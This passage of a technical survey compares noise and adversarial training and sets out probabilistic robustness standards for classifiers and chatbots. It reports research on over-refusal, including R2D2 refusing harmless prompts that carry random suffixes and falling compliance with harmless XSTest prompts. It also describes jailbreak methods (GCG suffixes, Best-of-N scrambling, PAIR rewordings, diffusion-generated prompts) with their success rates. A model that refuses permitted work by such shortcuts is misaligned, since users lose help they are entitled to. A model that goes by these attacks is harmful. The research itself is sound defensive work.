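All of these perturbations came from a computer. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, asked whether robustness to them predicts robustness to unmodified photographs from new sources. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Because more accurate models do better on almost any test, they counted only the accuracy beyond what an ordinary model of the same standard would achieve. If $\text{acc}_1$ is a model's accuracy on the usual test set, $\text{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the new one, and $\beta$ the trend among ordinary models, then the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

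$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

One of the new test sets, ImageNetV2, contains new photographs collected by the same process as the original ImageNet test set. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to simulated corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks.

Adversarial training helped with some natural variation. In two video tests, a model had to label a frame and its near-identical neighbours, and was scored on the worst frame of the group, which is a natural version of a worst case over tiny changes. Adversarially trained models scored 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points above the trend on these tests. But they were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on these frames than comparable models without the training, because they had lost so much accuracy overall. On a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions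 of objects, one adversarially trained model did gain 5.7 points in accuracy. Only training on much larger and more diverse datasets helped across several kinds of natural variation, and its benefits were small and inconsistent.

### From chosen edits to typos in translation

For text, *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2018) compares the two kinds of training unusually directly. It uses four edits (replacing, inserting, deleting or swapping letters) in roughly the proportions found in real misspellings. One model was trained on random edits, and another on edits estimated from the model's gradients to do the most damage to each word. The table gives BLEU scores for translation from French.

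| Training text | Clean test | Real misspellings | Keyboard typos | Random edits | Chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 37.5 | 19.2 | 12.1 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Random edits | 34.5 | 21.6 | 28.5 | 32.6 | 13.6 |
| Chosen edits | 37.2 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 31.9 |
| Chosen edits, real misspellings and scrambled words | 37.8 | 30.3 | 29.4 | 32.0 | 30.0 |

Training on adversarially chosen edits protected against random edits as well as training on random edits did, and slightly better against real misspellings. The German and Czech results follow the same pattern. Training on random edits gave only partial protection against adversarially chosen ones.

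The comparison isn't entirely fair to random edits. The model trained on chosen edits was also trained on clean text, which the researchers found necessary for a good score on the clean test. For the model trained on random edits, the attack started from text that already contained random edits, so the text was damaged twice, and the score of 13.6 probably understates how much protection the training gave. The attack was also quick, picking every edit in a single step, and the other model had trained on the same attack.

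Both models still had trouble with real misspellings. Including them in training raised the score from 23.7 to 30.3, more than the choice between random and chosen edits did.

### R2D2 and random suffixes

In chatbots, robustness from adversarial training can seem to transfer to noise when it does not. Vega and colleagues tested R2D2, a model trained against GCG suffixes fixed at 20 tokens, and compared it with Zephyr 7B, a chat model without the adversarial training. They appended random characters instead of optimized ones, in ten lengths from 5 to 50 characters, with about 25 characters corresponding to the training length.

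R2D2's protection carried over to random suffixes at least as long as those in training. Compliance with harmful requests kept falling somewhat even beyond 25 characters, but the protection began to disappear with shorter suffixes. Vega and colleagues point out that image classifiers usually show the opposite pattern and are protected only against perturbations no larger than those in training. The difference makes sense because a larger limit on changes to a picture also allows the smaller changes, so training against the larger limit covers both. A 5-character suffix is not a special case of a 20-token suffix, and the training did not require the model to handle it.

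The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests with a random suffix. Vega and colleagues added suffixes to 80 ordinary prompts, and refusals rose with suffix length up to around 25 characters, then levelled off. Many of the refusals used the exact sentence from R2D2's training, "Sorry, I can't do that."

This suggests that the model had learned a shortcut. In its training, a long string of gibberish always came with a harmful request and a refusal. A model can reduce its loss on such data by recognizing the harm despite the gibberish, or by refusing whenever it sees gibberish. The second rule is simpler and works against both GCG and long random suffixes, so it would look like successful transfer in a test that used only harmful prompts. It fails when an attacker uses ordinary language, which fits the high success rate of PAIR against R2D2. It could also make the model refuse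 harmless questions that contain an error code or a garbled line.

The shortcut may not explain all of R2D2's protection, because the model also became somewhat safer against random edits inside the request, where there is no suffix to react to. Vega and colleagues propose, but didn't test, adding harmless prompts with suffixes to the training data so that a suffix would no longer predict a refusal.

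Training on embedding attacks transfers to noise more convincingly. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B with Best-of-N, an attack that repeatedly sends randomly scrambled versions of a request. The attack succeeded on 99 of 100 harmful requests before the training and on none afterwards, although the training had included no typos. The model became more cautious with harmless requests, but it hadn't just learned to refuse everything, because another attack still succeeded on 88 of the 100 harmful requests.

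### From adversarial training to natural rewording

That other attack used fluent rewordings. Hu and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model may refuse a harmful request but answer the same request when it is put in the past tense or in another language. They built a broader test of this weakness but didn't measure those two cases.

One paper divides the error of adversarial training into two parts. The first comes from an imperfect search for the worst perturbation of each training prompt, and the second from training prompts that cover only a small part of what people might write. Embedding attacks reduce the first error, but they explore only the neighbourhood of each prompt in a fixed list. A past-tense version of a request may lie outside all those neighbourhoods.

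Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates new starting points:

1. Take a harmful answer from a list covering 100 kinds of harmful request.
2. Use a diffusion language model to write 1,000 prompts that could have led to that answer. Ordinary language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere, so it can work backwards from an answer to a prompt.
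3. Send these prompts to the model that needs protection, and keep the 16 that get the most harmful answers.
4. Run embedding attacks on the 1,600 remaining prompts and train the model to refuse.

With $\hat y$ for the harmful answer, $p(x\mid\hat y)$ for the diffusion model's distribution of prompts and $\delta$ for the change to the embeddings, the main part of the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x\mid\hat y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \ell_\theta(x+\delta,\hat y)\Big]$$

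A further term keeps the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to what they were.

Hu and colleagues prove that the risk under the diffusion model's prompts differs from the risk under real ones by at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\varepsilon$ is the average total variation distance between the two prompt distributions. The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small, which is an assumption. It also doesn't cover the third step, which deliberately changes the distribution by keeping the most damaging prompts.

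The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests. "Diffusion prompts" is an attack that generates prompts as in the second step. In the "any attack" column, a request counts as broken if at least one method succeeded, including simply asking repeatedly. The last column shows how often the model complied with XSTest's prompts, which sound alarming but are harmless.

| Added training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest compliance |
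|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Embedding attacks | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT (embedding and token attacks) | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Earlier adversarial training methods barely reduced how often the diffusion prompts succeeded. DAT reduced it by about two thirds while matching the other methods against random noise. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests after DAT, compared with 75% after MixAT.

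Most of this advantage comes from one column, where the attack prompts came from the same kind of generator as DAT's training prompts. The test requests came from a different benchmark, but DAT had already trained on that style of prompt, much as R2D2 had trained on GCG suffixes. Testing on past-tense and translated requests would better show whether DAT covers natural rewording in general. Some indirect evidence suggests that it might. Diffusion prompts that worked on one model also worked on other models much more often than GCG suffixes or scrambled text did, so they seem to exploit gaps common to many models' safety training.

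The selection of prompts mattered as much as their variety. Hu and colleagues also trained a model on the 16 least effective prompts for each kind of request. At equal compliance with harmless prompts, it resisted only 39% of the diffusion attacks, compared with 78% when trained on the 16 most effective. A model trained on a single effective prompt per kind of request resisted 46%. DAT's wider distribution therefore represents damaging cases rather than average ones, because DAT searches for damaging prompts first among the fluent, varied prompts it generates and then around each prompt's embeddings.

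### From noise training to adversarial prompts

Few experiments test this direction directly. The translation experiment is the clearest, but it used small networks and did not involve refusals. Gu and colleagues trained chatbots to refuse despite noise in their activations, but tested them on plain harmful requests, without optimized attacks. In Casper and colleagues' experiment on Redwood's injury data, training with random noise in the activations sometimes did as well against human-written attacks as latent adversarial training.

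The "diffusion prompts only" row in Hu's table comes close to a test of transfer in chatbots. The model in that row trained on varied rewordings but not on embedding attacks. GCG's success rate fell from 39% to 20% and PAIR's from 30% to 13%, so the model gained some protection against optimized prompts it had never seen. Scrambled text still succeeded on 88% of requests. The training rewordings were chosen for their effectiveness and were not random noise, so the result may be weak evidence about training on typos.

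The missing experiment would be simple. A developer could train a chatbot to refuse harmful prompts that contain random typos, with equally noisy harmless prompts as a control, and then attack it with Best-of-N, GCG and PAIR. Noise training would probably help most against Best-of-N, whose prompts come from a noise distribution that training can imitate. There is little reason to expect it to help much against PAIR's fluent rewordings.

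### The cost in accuracy on clean inputs

When a network gets better at noise and worse at fog, the trade-off is between two kinds of perturbation. People often confuse this with a loss of accuracy on unperturbed inputs, like the 11-point drop from adversarial training in the benchmark of 222 networks. More varied training can reduce the trade-off between perturbations, but it may not prevent the loss of accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

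Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the second trade-off is sometimes unavoidable. Their example has two classes, A and B. Each input has one strong feature, which indicates the right class 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each a normal random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.03 in class A and −0.03 in class B. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign indicates the right class 99.87% of the time.

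An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can make the weak features of class A look exactly like those of class B. A classifier that relies on the average of the weak features is then right only 0.13% of the time. If the direction of each shift is random instead, the shifts almost cancel out in the average, and the same classifier's accuracy stays above 99.8%.

Using the strong feature more would help against the attack, but it costs accuracy. Consider an input whose strong feature indicates A and whose weak features indicate B. Under attack, 95% of inputs from class A look like this. Without an attack, 5% of inputs from class B do. A classifier that answers A gets the attacked inputs right and the natural ones wrong, so it gains 19 points of robust accuracy for each point of ordinary accuracy that it gives up. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the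 classifier's ordinary error rate is at most $\delta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both measures. More data can't remove this trade-off, because it comes from the data distribution.

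Researchers dispute whether real data are like this. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. Its measurements suggest that images from different classes are rarely close enough for a small perturbation to turn one into the other. If so, a classifier that is both accurate and robust should be possible on the standard test sets, and the loss of accuracy would be a fault of current training methods. Tsipras and colleagues accept that such classifiers may exist for some datasets but note that today's models might still depend on fragile features. They also found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when training data are scarce.

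Some errors are unavoidable if the perturbation set includes edits that change a prompt's meaning, as with "bomb" and "bombe". Otherwise, the loss of general ability has sometimes been small. In Hu's experiments, training on embedding attacks lowered Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.8% to 63.7%. In the translation experiment, training on chosen edits lowered the clean score by 0.4 points.

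### The cost in refusals of harmless requests

A model can keep its knowledge and still become less useful by refusing more. Llama-3-8B's MMLU score stayed the same, but its compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts fell from 66.0% to 46.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that latent adversarial training had only minimal side effects, including on compliance with harmless requests. Yet in Hu's tests, a Llama-3-8B model trained this way complied with only 44.4% of the XSTest prompts. The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference, since XSTest's harmless prompts resemble harmful ones.

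Because refusing more requests also lowers the attack success rate, Hu and colleagues varied the strength of each method and compared the results at equal compliance. DAT resisted diffusion prompts better than the other methods at every level of compliance. Even when it complied about as often as the original model, it was about as robust as earlier methods at their usual, more cautious settings. Some of its advantage therefore comes from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately.

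The harmless examples in the training data strongly affect this trade-off. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* took harmful training queries and removed only the harmful part, leaving harmless requests with much of the original wording. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these requests before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone. Mixing in ordinary harmless examples, with four times the weight of the harmful ones, lowered the refusal rate only to 71%. The model refused requests less often when they resembled the harmful queries less closely.

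The remedy was to use such stripped-down requests as the harmless training examples. The model refused 96% of school maths problems when trained with about 22,000 general-purpose examples, but only 1% when trained with 248 matched examples. On a harder set of harmless prompts, refusals fell from nearly 100% to 59%. However, the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. Adding suffixes to R2D2's harmless prompts relies on the same idea. If harmful and harmless examples share every superficial feature, the model can only tell them apart by the harm itself.

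## Training objectives and estimates between the average and the worst case

Noise training lowers the average failure rate but hardly hinders an attacker, while adversarial training often reduces accuracy or makes a model refuse more harmless requests. Some researchers have therefore proposed standards between the two. The best known allows a model to fail on a small, stated fraction of perturbations. A developer has to train the model to meet this standard and then check that it does. Checking is hard when the permitted failures are too rare to observe.

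### Failing on at most a fraction ρ

In the 2022 paper that gave the formulas for average-case and worst-case risk, Robey and colleagues also propose probabilistically robust learning. The developer chooses a distribution $\mu$ over perturbations and a tolerance $\rho$. An input counts as a failure only if

$$P_{g\sim\mu}\big[h(g(x))\neq y\big]>\rho$$

and training tries to minimize the share of such inputs. The harmful request in the running example, with its failure rate of 0.02%, passes at $\rho=0.1\%$ and fails at $\rho=0.01\%$. At $\rho=0$ the standard is practically the worst case.

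Training can't use this pass-or-fail rule directly, because a slight change in the weights usually doesn't change the number of failures. For a loss that varies smoothly, the counterpart is a quantile, the smallest value that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$. Suppose a prompt has ten equally likely perturbations. Eight have a loss of 0, one has a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10, so the average is 1.1 and the maximum is 10. With $\rho=20\%$ the quantile is 0, since only two of the ten losses are above 0. It would still be 0 if the largest loss were 10,000, so a training objective that uses only the quantile wouldn't penalize that loss.

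Robey and colleagues therefore train with conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. It is the mean loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of cases. The worst fifth of the ten perturbations has losses of 1 and 10, so the CVaR is 5.5. It is never smaller than the quantile, which means that a low CVaR guarantees a low quantile. It also has a convenient formula:

$$\text{CVaR}=\min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{g\sim\mu}\big[\max(\ell-\alpha,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

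The number $\alpha$ marks where the tail begins. In the example, $\alpha=1$ gives 1 + 0.9/0.2 = 5.5, while $\alpha=2$ gives 6. Training goes as follows:

1. Draw several random perturbations of a training input and calculate their losses.
2. Adjust $\alpha$ until about a fraction $\rho$ of the losses lie above it.
3. Adjust the model's weights to reduce only the losses above $\alpha$.

The method doesn't require a search for the worst perturbation, but it requires many samples when $\rho$ is small. At $\rho=0.01\%$, a developer would have to draw an average of 10,000 versions of each prompt to get one from the tail.

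### Norms of the loss

In 2021, Rice and colleagues had proposed another way to move between the average and the maximum. They raise each loss to a power $q$, average the results and take the $q$-th root:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{g\sim\mu}\big[\ell^{\,q}\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

This equals the average at $q=1$ and approaches the maximum as $q$ grows. The table shows the results of both methods on the ten perturbations, before and after training that removes the smaller of the two losses.

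| Measure | Losses of 1 and 10 | Loss of 10 only |
|---|---|---|
| Average ($q=1$) | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Norm, $q=2$ | 3.18 | 3.16 |
| Norm, $q=4$ | 5.62 | 5.62 |
| Norm, $q=10$ | 7.94 | 7.94 |
| CVaR, worst fifth | 5.50 | 5.00 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 |

The norm with $q=4$ is about as large as the CVaR, but the smaller loss barely affects it, whereas the CVaR weights all losses in the tail equally.

Robey and colleagues object that $q$, unlike $\rho$, can't be read as the share of perturbations on which failure is acceptable. They also object that the norm is hard to calculate during training. In the example, ten random draws miss the loss of 10 about 35% of the time, and the estimated norm is then at most 1, whatever $q$ is. CVaR has the same difficulty when $\rho$ is small.

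### Results on images

Robey and colleagues tested these methods only on images. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. The random perturbations and the PGD attacks could both change each pixel value by up to 0.03.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Pictures correct under at least 99% of random perturbations | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 79.2% | 1.1% |
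| Norm of the loss | 85.1% | 74.8% | 3.2% |
| PGD attacks | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| CVaR | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

CVaR training made the network much more reliable under random perturbations with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but it gave no protection against the attack. Training with the norm did worse than ordinary training under random perturbations, though Robey and colleagues ran this comparison themselves and had to approximate the norm. As in the benchmark of 222 networks, adversarial training made correct answers more stable but less common. About 98% of the images the PGD-trained network classified correctly also passed the 99% test, compared with 94% for CVaR.

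The geometry of high dimensions explains why tolerating a few failures preserves so much accuracy. Suppose a flat boundary separates two classes and perturbations can have any length up to $\epsilon$. To withstand all of them, the classifier must keep the boundary at least $\epsilon$ away from a picture. But a perturbation drawn uniformly from this ball in 3,072 dimensions moves the picture towards the boundary by more than 4% of $\epsilon$ only 1% of the time. If the classifier may fail on $\rho=1\%$ of perturbations, a distance of 4% of $\epsilon$ is therefore enough. For two normally distributed classes and a linear classifier, Robey and colleagues prove that the gap between the best ordinary accuracy and the best probabilistic robustness shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions for any fixed $\rho$ above zero, but remains at $\rho=0$.

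### Unknown noise and softened attacks

A tolerance means little if the distribution $\mu$ is wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore measure robustness under the most damaging distribution in a set. They train a mixture of several normal distributions to generate random perturbations that make an image classifier fail as often as possible. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.06 per pixel value, one network kept 97.2% of its correct answers under uniform noise, 76.3% under the learned noise and none under the strongest attack.

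The paper calls the estimate conservative, but its results show that the generator doesn't always find the most damaging distribution. The network kept 73.3% of its correct answers when the generator had to use the same noise for every picture, and 84.2% when the noise could depend on the picture. The second generator could also have used the same noise for every picture, so a perfect search would have made it at least as damaging as the first. The true minimum share of correct answers kept may be well below the reported figures.

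*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) starts from adversarial attacks and makes them less extreme. It samples perturbations at random instead of using only the worst one, favouring those that are close to the original picture and have a high loss. It weights each example in proportion to $e^{-\beta\ell}$, so the most extreme ones count for less. CVaR training instead draws ordinary noise and keeps only the extreme cases.

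The method improved probabilistic robustness but reduced worst-case robustness. On CIFAR-10, one network trained with it kept 80.6% of its correct answers under the strongest noise, compared with 77.0% after PGD training, but its accuracy under attack was 32.5% instead of 45.8%. For a larger network on CIFAR-100, the result in noise was 67.1%, compared with 59.0% after PGD training, and accuracy under attack was 17.3% instead of 24.0%. These experiments also used only images.

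It is less clear that the weights cause the improvement. According to the paper's convergence theorem, exact weights would make the procedure average out to plain training on Gaussian noise. In practice, Zhang and colleagues use much weaker weighting and suggest $\beta=0.001$, at which an example with a loss of 10 counts only 1% less than one with a loss of 0. Removing the weights lowered the score under the strongest noise by 3.1 percentage points in one comparison and made no difference in another. Nearly equal weights seem unlikely to produce a 3-point difference, so the sampling of perturbations probably matters more.

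### Latent paraphrases

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, looked for an approach between the average and the worst case that would improve a language model's answer to the worst paraphrase of a question without requiring them to write that paraphrase. They used RobustAlpaca, a set of 100 questions with ten paraphrases each, and had a reward model score Llama-2-13B's answers. The paraphrase with the worst answer tended to be further from the original question in the model's hidden activations. This distance had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the drop in answer quality.

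Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP), therefore looks for a large change $\delta$ to the hidden activations that barely alters the loss on the correct answer:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad \big|\ell(\delta)-\ell(0)\big|\le\epsilon$$

LAP then holds $\delta$ fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss with the change in place. Latent adversarial training chooses the change in the opposite way, by limiting its size and maximizing the loss. LAP limits the loss as a proxy for keeping the question's meaning, assuming that a faithful paraphrase doesn't make the right answer much less likely. But LAP is meant to fix the cases where a paraphrase does exactly that, and the limit excludes them. LAP may work by making the model less sensitive to large shifts in general.

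Fu and Barez fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and had a judge compare the answers with GPT-4's. For each question, they took the lowest win rate among its versions, then averaged these rates over all the questions. LAP raised this worst-case win rate by 0.5 to 4 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. With only 100 questions, gains at the lower end of that range could easily be chance. The test measured answer quality, so it doesn't show whether LAP would make refusals more consistent.

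### Forecasts from the upper tail

Direct testing is slow when $\rho$ is small, because it takes about $3/\rho$ trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that a single prompt meets the standard.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, avoid most of these trials by measuring each query's elicitation probability instead of only recording success or failure. The elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled answer to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. For a specific harmful answer, a developer can calculate it in a single pass from the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, without the model writing the answer. Two queries with elicitation probabilities of $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-4}$ would look equally safe in an ordinary test, because the model practically always refuses both.

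The forecast extends the upper end of this distribution. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-c}$$

and fit the constants $C$ and $c$ to the ten highest values in the test set. Suppose one query in 100 exceeds $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 exceeds $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved, so it should halve again with every further tenfold increase. One query in 10,000 would exceed $10^{-2}$, one in 100,000 would exceed $10^{-1}$, and one in a million would exceed about 32%. The formula comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, but the theory allows other kinds of tail too.

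To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to predict the result for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by no more than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only those with the highest probabilities.

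The probability of one exact sentence is a narrow measure of harm, because a model can give the same information in many wordings. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku measured how many of at least 100 sampled answers per query contained a key term. The forecasts' average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, partly because 100 samples can't register very small probabilities, which narrowed the range of values. In three cases out of four, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would exceed 50%.

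The method relies on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the later ones, and on the straight-line trend continuing. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, one unusual test query can change the forecast a lot. A cluster of dangerous queries too rare to appear in the test set would not affect the forecast at all. Jones and colleagues considered only attackers who don't adapt to the model's replies. An attacker who adapts changes the distribution of queries, so the forecast no longer applies.

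### Low-probability estimation

Wu and Hilton (2024) pose a stricter version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimate the probability that a model's most likely next token is a particular rare one, given an exact distribution of inputs. They tested models with one, two and four layers on inputs made of independently drawn tokens. The true probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion samples, were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually return zero.

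Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output common, then corrects for the change. Suppose an input that produces the rare output has a probability of $10^{-9}$ under the original distribution and 1% under the new one. It comes up in 1% of samples, and each occurrence is given a weight of $10^{-9}/0.01=10^{-7}$, so on average it adds the correct $10^{-9}$ to the estimate. The method works only if a search finds inputs that produce the rare output, and one of Wu and Hilton's versions uses a search method taken from GCG.

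Activation extrapolation doesn't need inputs that produce the rare token. Wu and Hilton's main version records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would produce the rare token. In this way, 65,536 real samples could supply 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is accurate if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

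Importance sampling gave the better estimates in Wu and Hilton's comparison. However, they first adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because it had found no input that produced them. Activation extrapolation overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

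Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into more common steps. A probability of one in a billion is the product of nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten. The method starts with a population of simulated activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, replaces the rest with altered copies of the survivors, and repeats. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some were far too low. When Parulekar and Liu weighted errors in both directions about equally, their method did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When they penalized underestimates more heavily, the older extrapolation method did better because it erred on the high side, which may suit a developer who worries more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm.

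None of this is close to a safety test for a chatbot, because the models are tiny, real prompts don't consist of independent tokens, and a harmful answer is more than one token long. Some simulated activations may also correspond to no possible text. Parulekar and Liu describe 2026 work by Angell and colleagues that comes closer to practice. It estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed query by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference between the two versions.

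Wu and Hilton are nevertheless more interested in extrapolation, because estimating a probability can be easier than finding an example. Nobody can find an input that a secure hash function turns into a chosen output, but anyone can calculate the probability of that output by treating the function's outputs as random. A developer could also train a model to lower the estimated probability of harm. Training against an importance sampling estimate would essentially be adversarial training, because the estimate depends on failing inputs that a search has found. An extrapolated estimate doesn't need such inputs, so training against it might reduce failures that no search has found. Wu and Hilton proposed this kind of training but didn't test it, and a model might learn to lower the estimate without becoming safer.

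### Whether an attacker can find the permitted failures

One objection to a standard that permits failures on a fraction $\rho$ of perturbations is that an attacker will look for those failures. A smaller $\rho$ makes the search longer for an attacker who tries perturbations at random, because the first success takes at least $1/\rho$ attempts on average.

The developer's work grows just as fast, though, and the developer has to test every prompt because an attacker needs only one that works. Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues could reduce the amount of testing by a factor of perhaps a hundred, as long as the tail has the expected shape.

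The reply is much weaker against an attacker who has a better method than guessing. The table uses the earlier flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, with a classifier that only just meets the standard.

| Permitted fraction ρ | Average number of random attempts | Distance to the boundary, as a share of the longest permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 4% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 9% |
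| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 11% |

Reducing $\rho$ by a factor of ten million makes random guessing impractical, but an attacker who can compute the right direction still needs only about a ninth of the permitted change. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this. After CVaR training, 88.6% of images withstood at least 99% of random perturbations, but PGD succeeded on nearly all of them.

Guided search is harder with text than with images, and how long it takes depends on how much the attacker learns from each failed attempt, which $\rho$ doesn't measure. The attacker also doesn't have to draw from $\mu$. A fluent rewording may have practically no chance of arising from random typos, so a model can meet a very strict tolerance for typos and still comply with the rewording. Hu and colleagues' Llama-3-8B had much the same weakness after training on embedding attacks.

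## How threat, frequency and severity decide the target

A developer who tolerates failure on a small fraction of prompts must decide how small that fraction should be and which prompts to count. Both decisions depend on who sends the prompts, how often each kind arrives and how much harm a failure does. A typo that triggers a needless refusal wastes a few seconds of the user's time. A disguised request for help with a weapon is much rarer, but a useful answer to it could lead to deaths.

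### The case for worst-case training

An average failure rate understates the danger from attackers because they can discard hundreds of failed prompts, keep the one that works and share it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, gives particular weight to universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without redesign. OpenAI thinks some probably exist for any model built on deep learning. Once somebody publishes one, the share of attacks that succeed jumps even though the model hasn't changed.

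Some harms are also irreversible. Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. In its model, an agent goes through a series of episodes, and a single catastrophic one counts as total failure, however well the others went. During training, the developer can ask an "oracle", such as a human reviewer, whether any sequence of observations and actions, real or hypothetical, is catastrophic, but after deployment there is no time to ask.

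If the developer could query the oracle without limit, they could run the agent in every possible environment, add each catastrophe to the training data with a penalty, and repeat until none remained. Christiano argues that this process ends if the agent is a competent learner, but the search takes exponentially long. Adversarial training replaces the search with a second model, the adversary, which acts as the environment and wins if the agent does something catastrophic. The two play a fixed number of games before each real episode. Whenever the adversary wins, the agent trains on that game and the count restarts.

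The adversary in training stands in for anything the world might produce, so this argument holds even without attackers. If a model answers a billion requests, a one-in-a-million problem will come up about a thousand times. But Christiano wants the oracle to object only if the agent made a terrible decision in a plausible situation that it could reasonably have been expected to handle. He also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever happens. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that this can't hold if the oracle judges outcomes alone, since some environments end in disaster regardless of what the agent does. Christiano doubts that adversarial training can work on its own, though he expects it to combine well with other methods.

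### The case for natural prompts

Most people who use a chatbot aren't attacking it. For them, what matters is how it handles their own typos, dialects and half-finished sentences. Christiano's later *Low-stakes alignment* describes when average performance is enough. Let $D$ be the most that any single decision can matter, $k$ the number of decisions a model makes before its developer can retrain it on the results, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-behaved model, within a constant multiple of

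$$D\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

When the number of decisions $T$ grows a hundredfold, the limit on total loss grows only tenfold, so the permitted loss per decision falls to a tenth. The developer doesn't have to anticipate unusual inputs, because the model can fail on them for a while and then learn from them. Such a limit is proven for a simple class of training problems (those with convex losses), and Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but can't prove it.

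The bound is useful only if $Dk$, the damage that can occur before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Needless refusals easily meet this condition, but detailed help with a weapon doesn't. Retraining also requires somebody to notice the failure, and successful attackers, unlike users who complain about refusals, have every reason to keep quiet.

Another argument for natural prompts is that research on attacks often studies the wrong attacker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that most papers on defences analysed toy games with no connection to a specific security problem. One of their examples is a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade automated copyright detection. The standard game allows only tiny changes to the picture, but real pirates crop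 it or film a television screen, because their viewers accept obvious changes as long as they can follow the fight.

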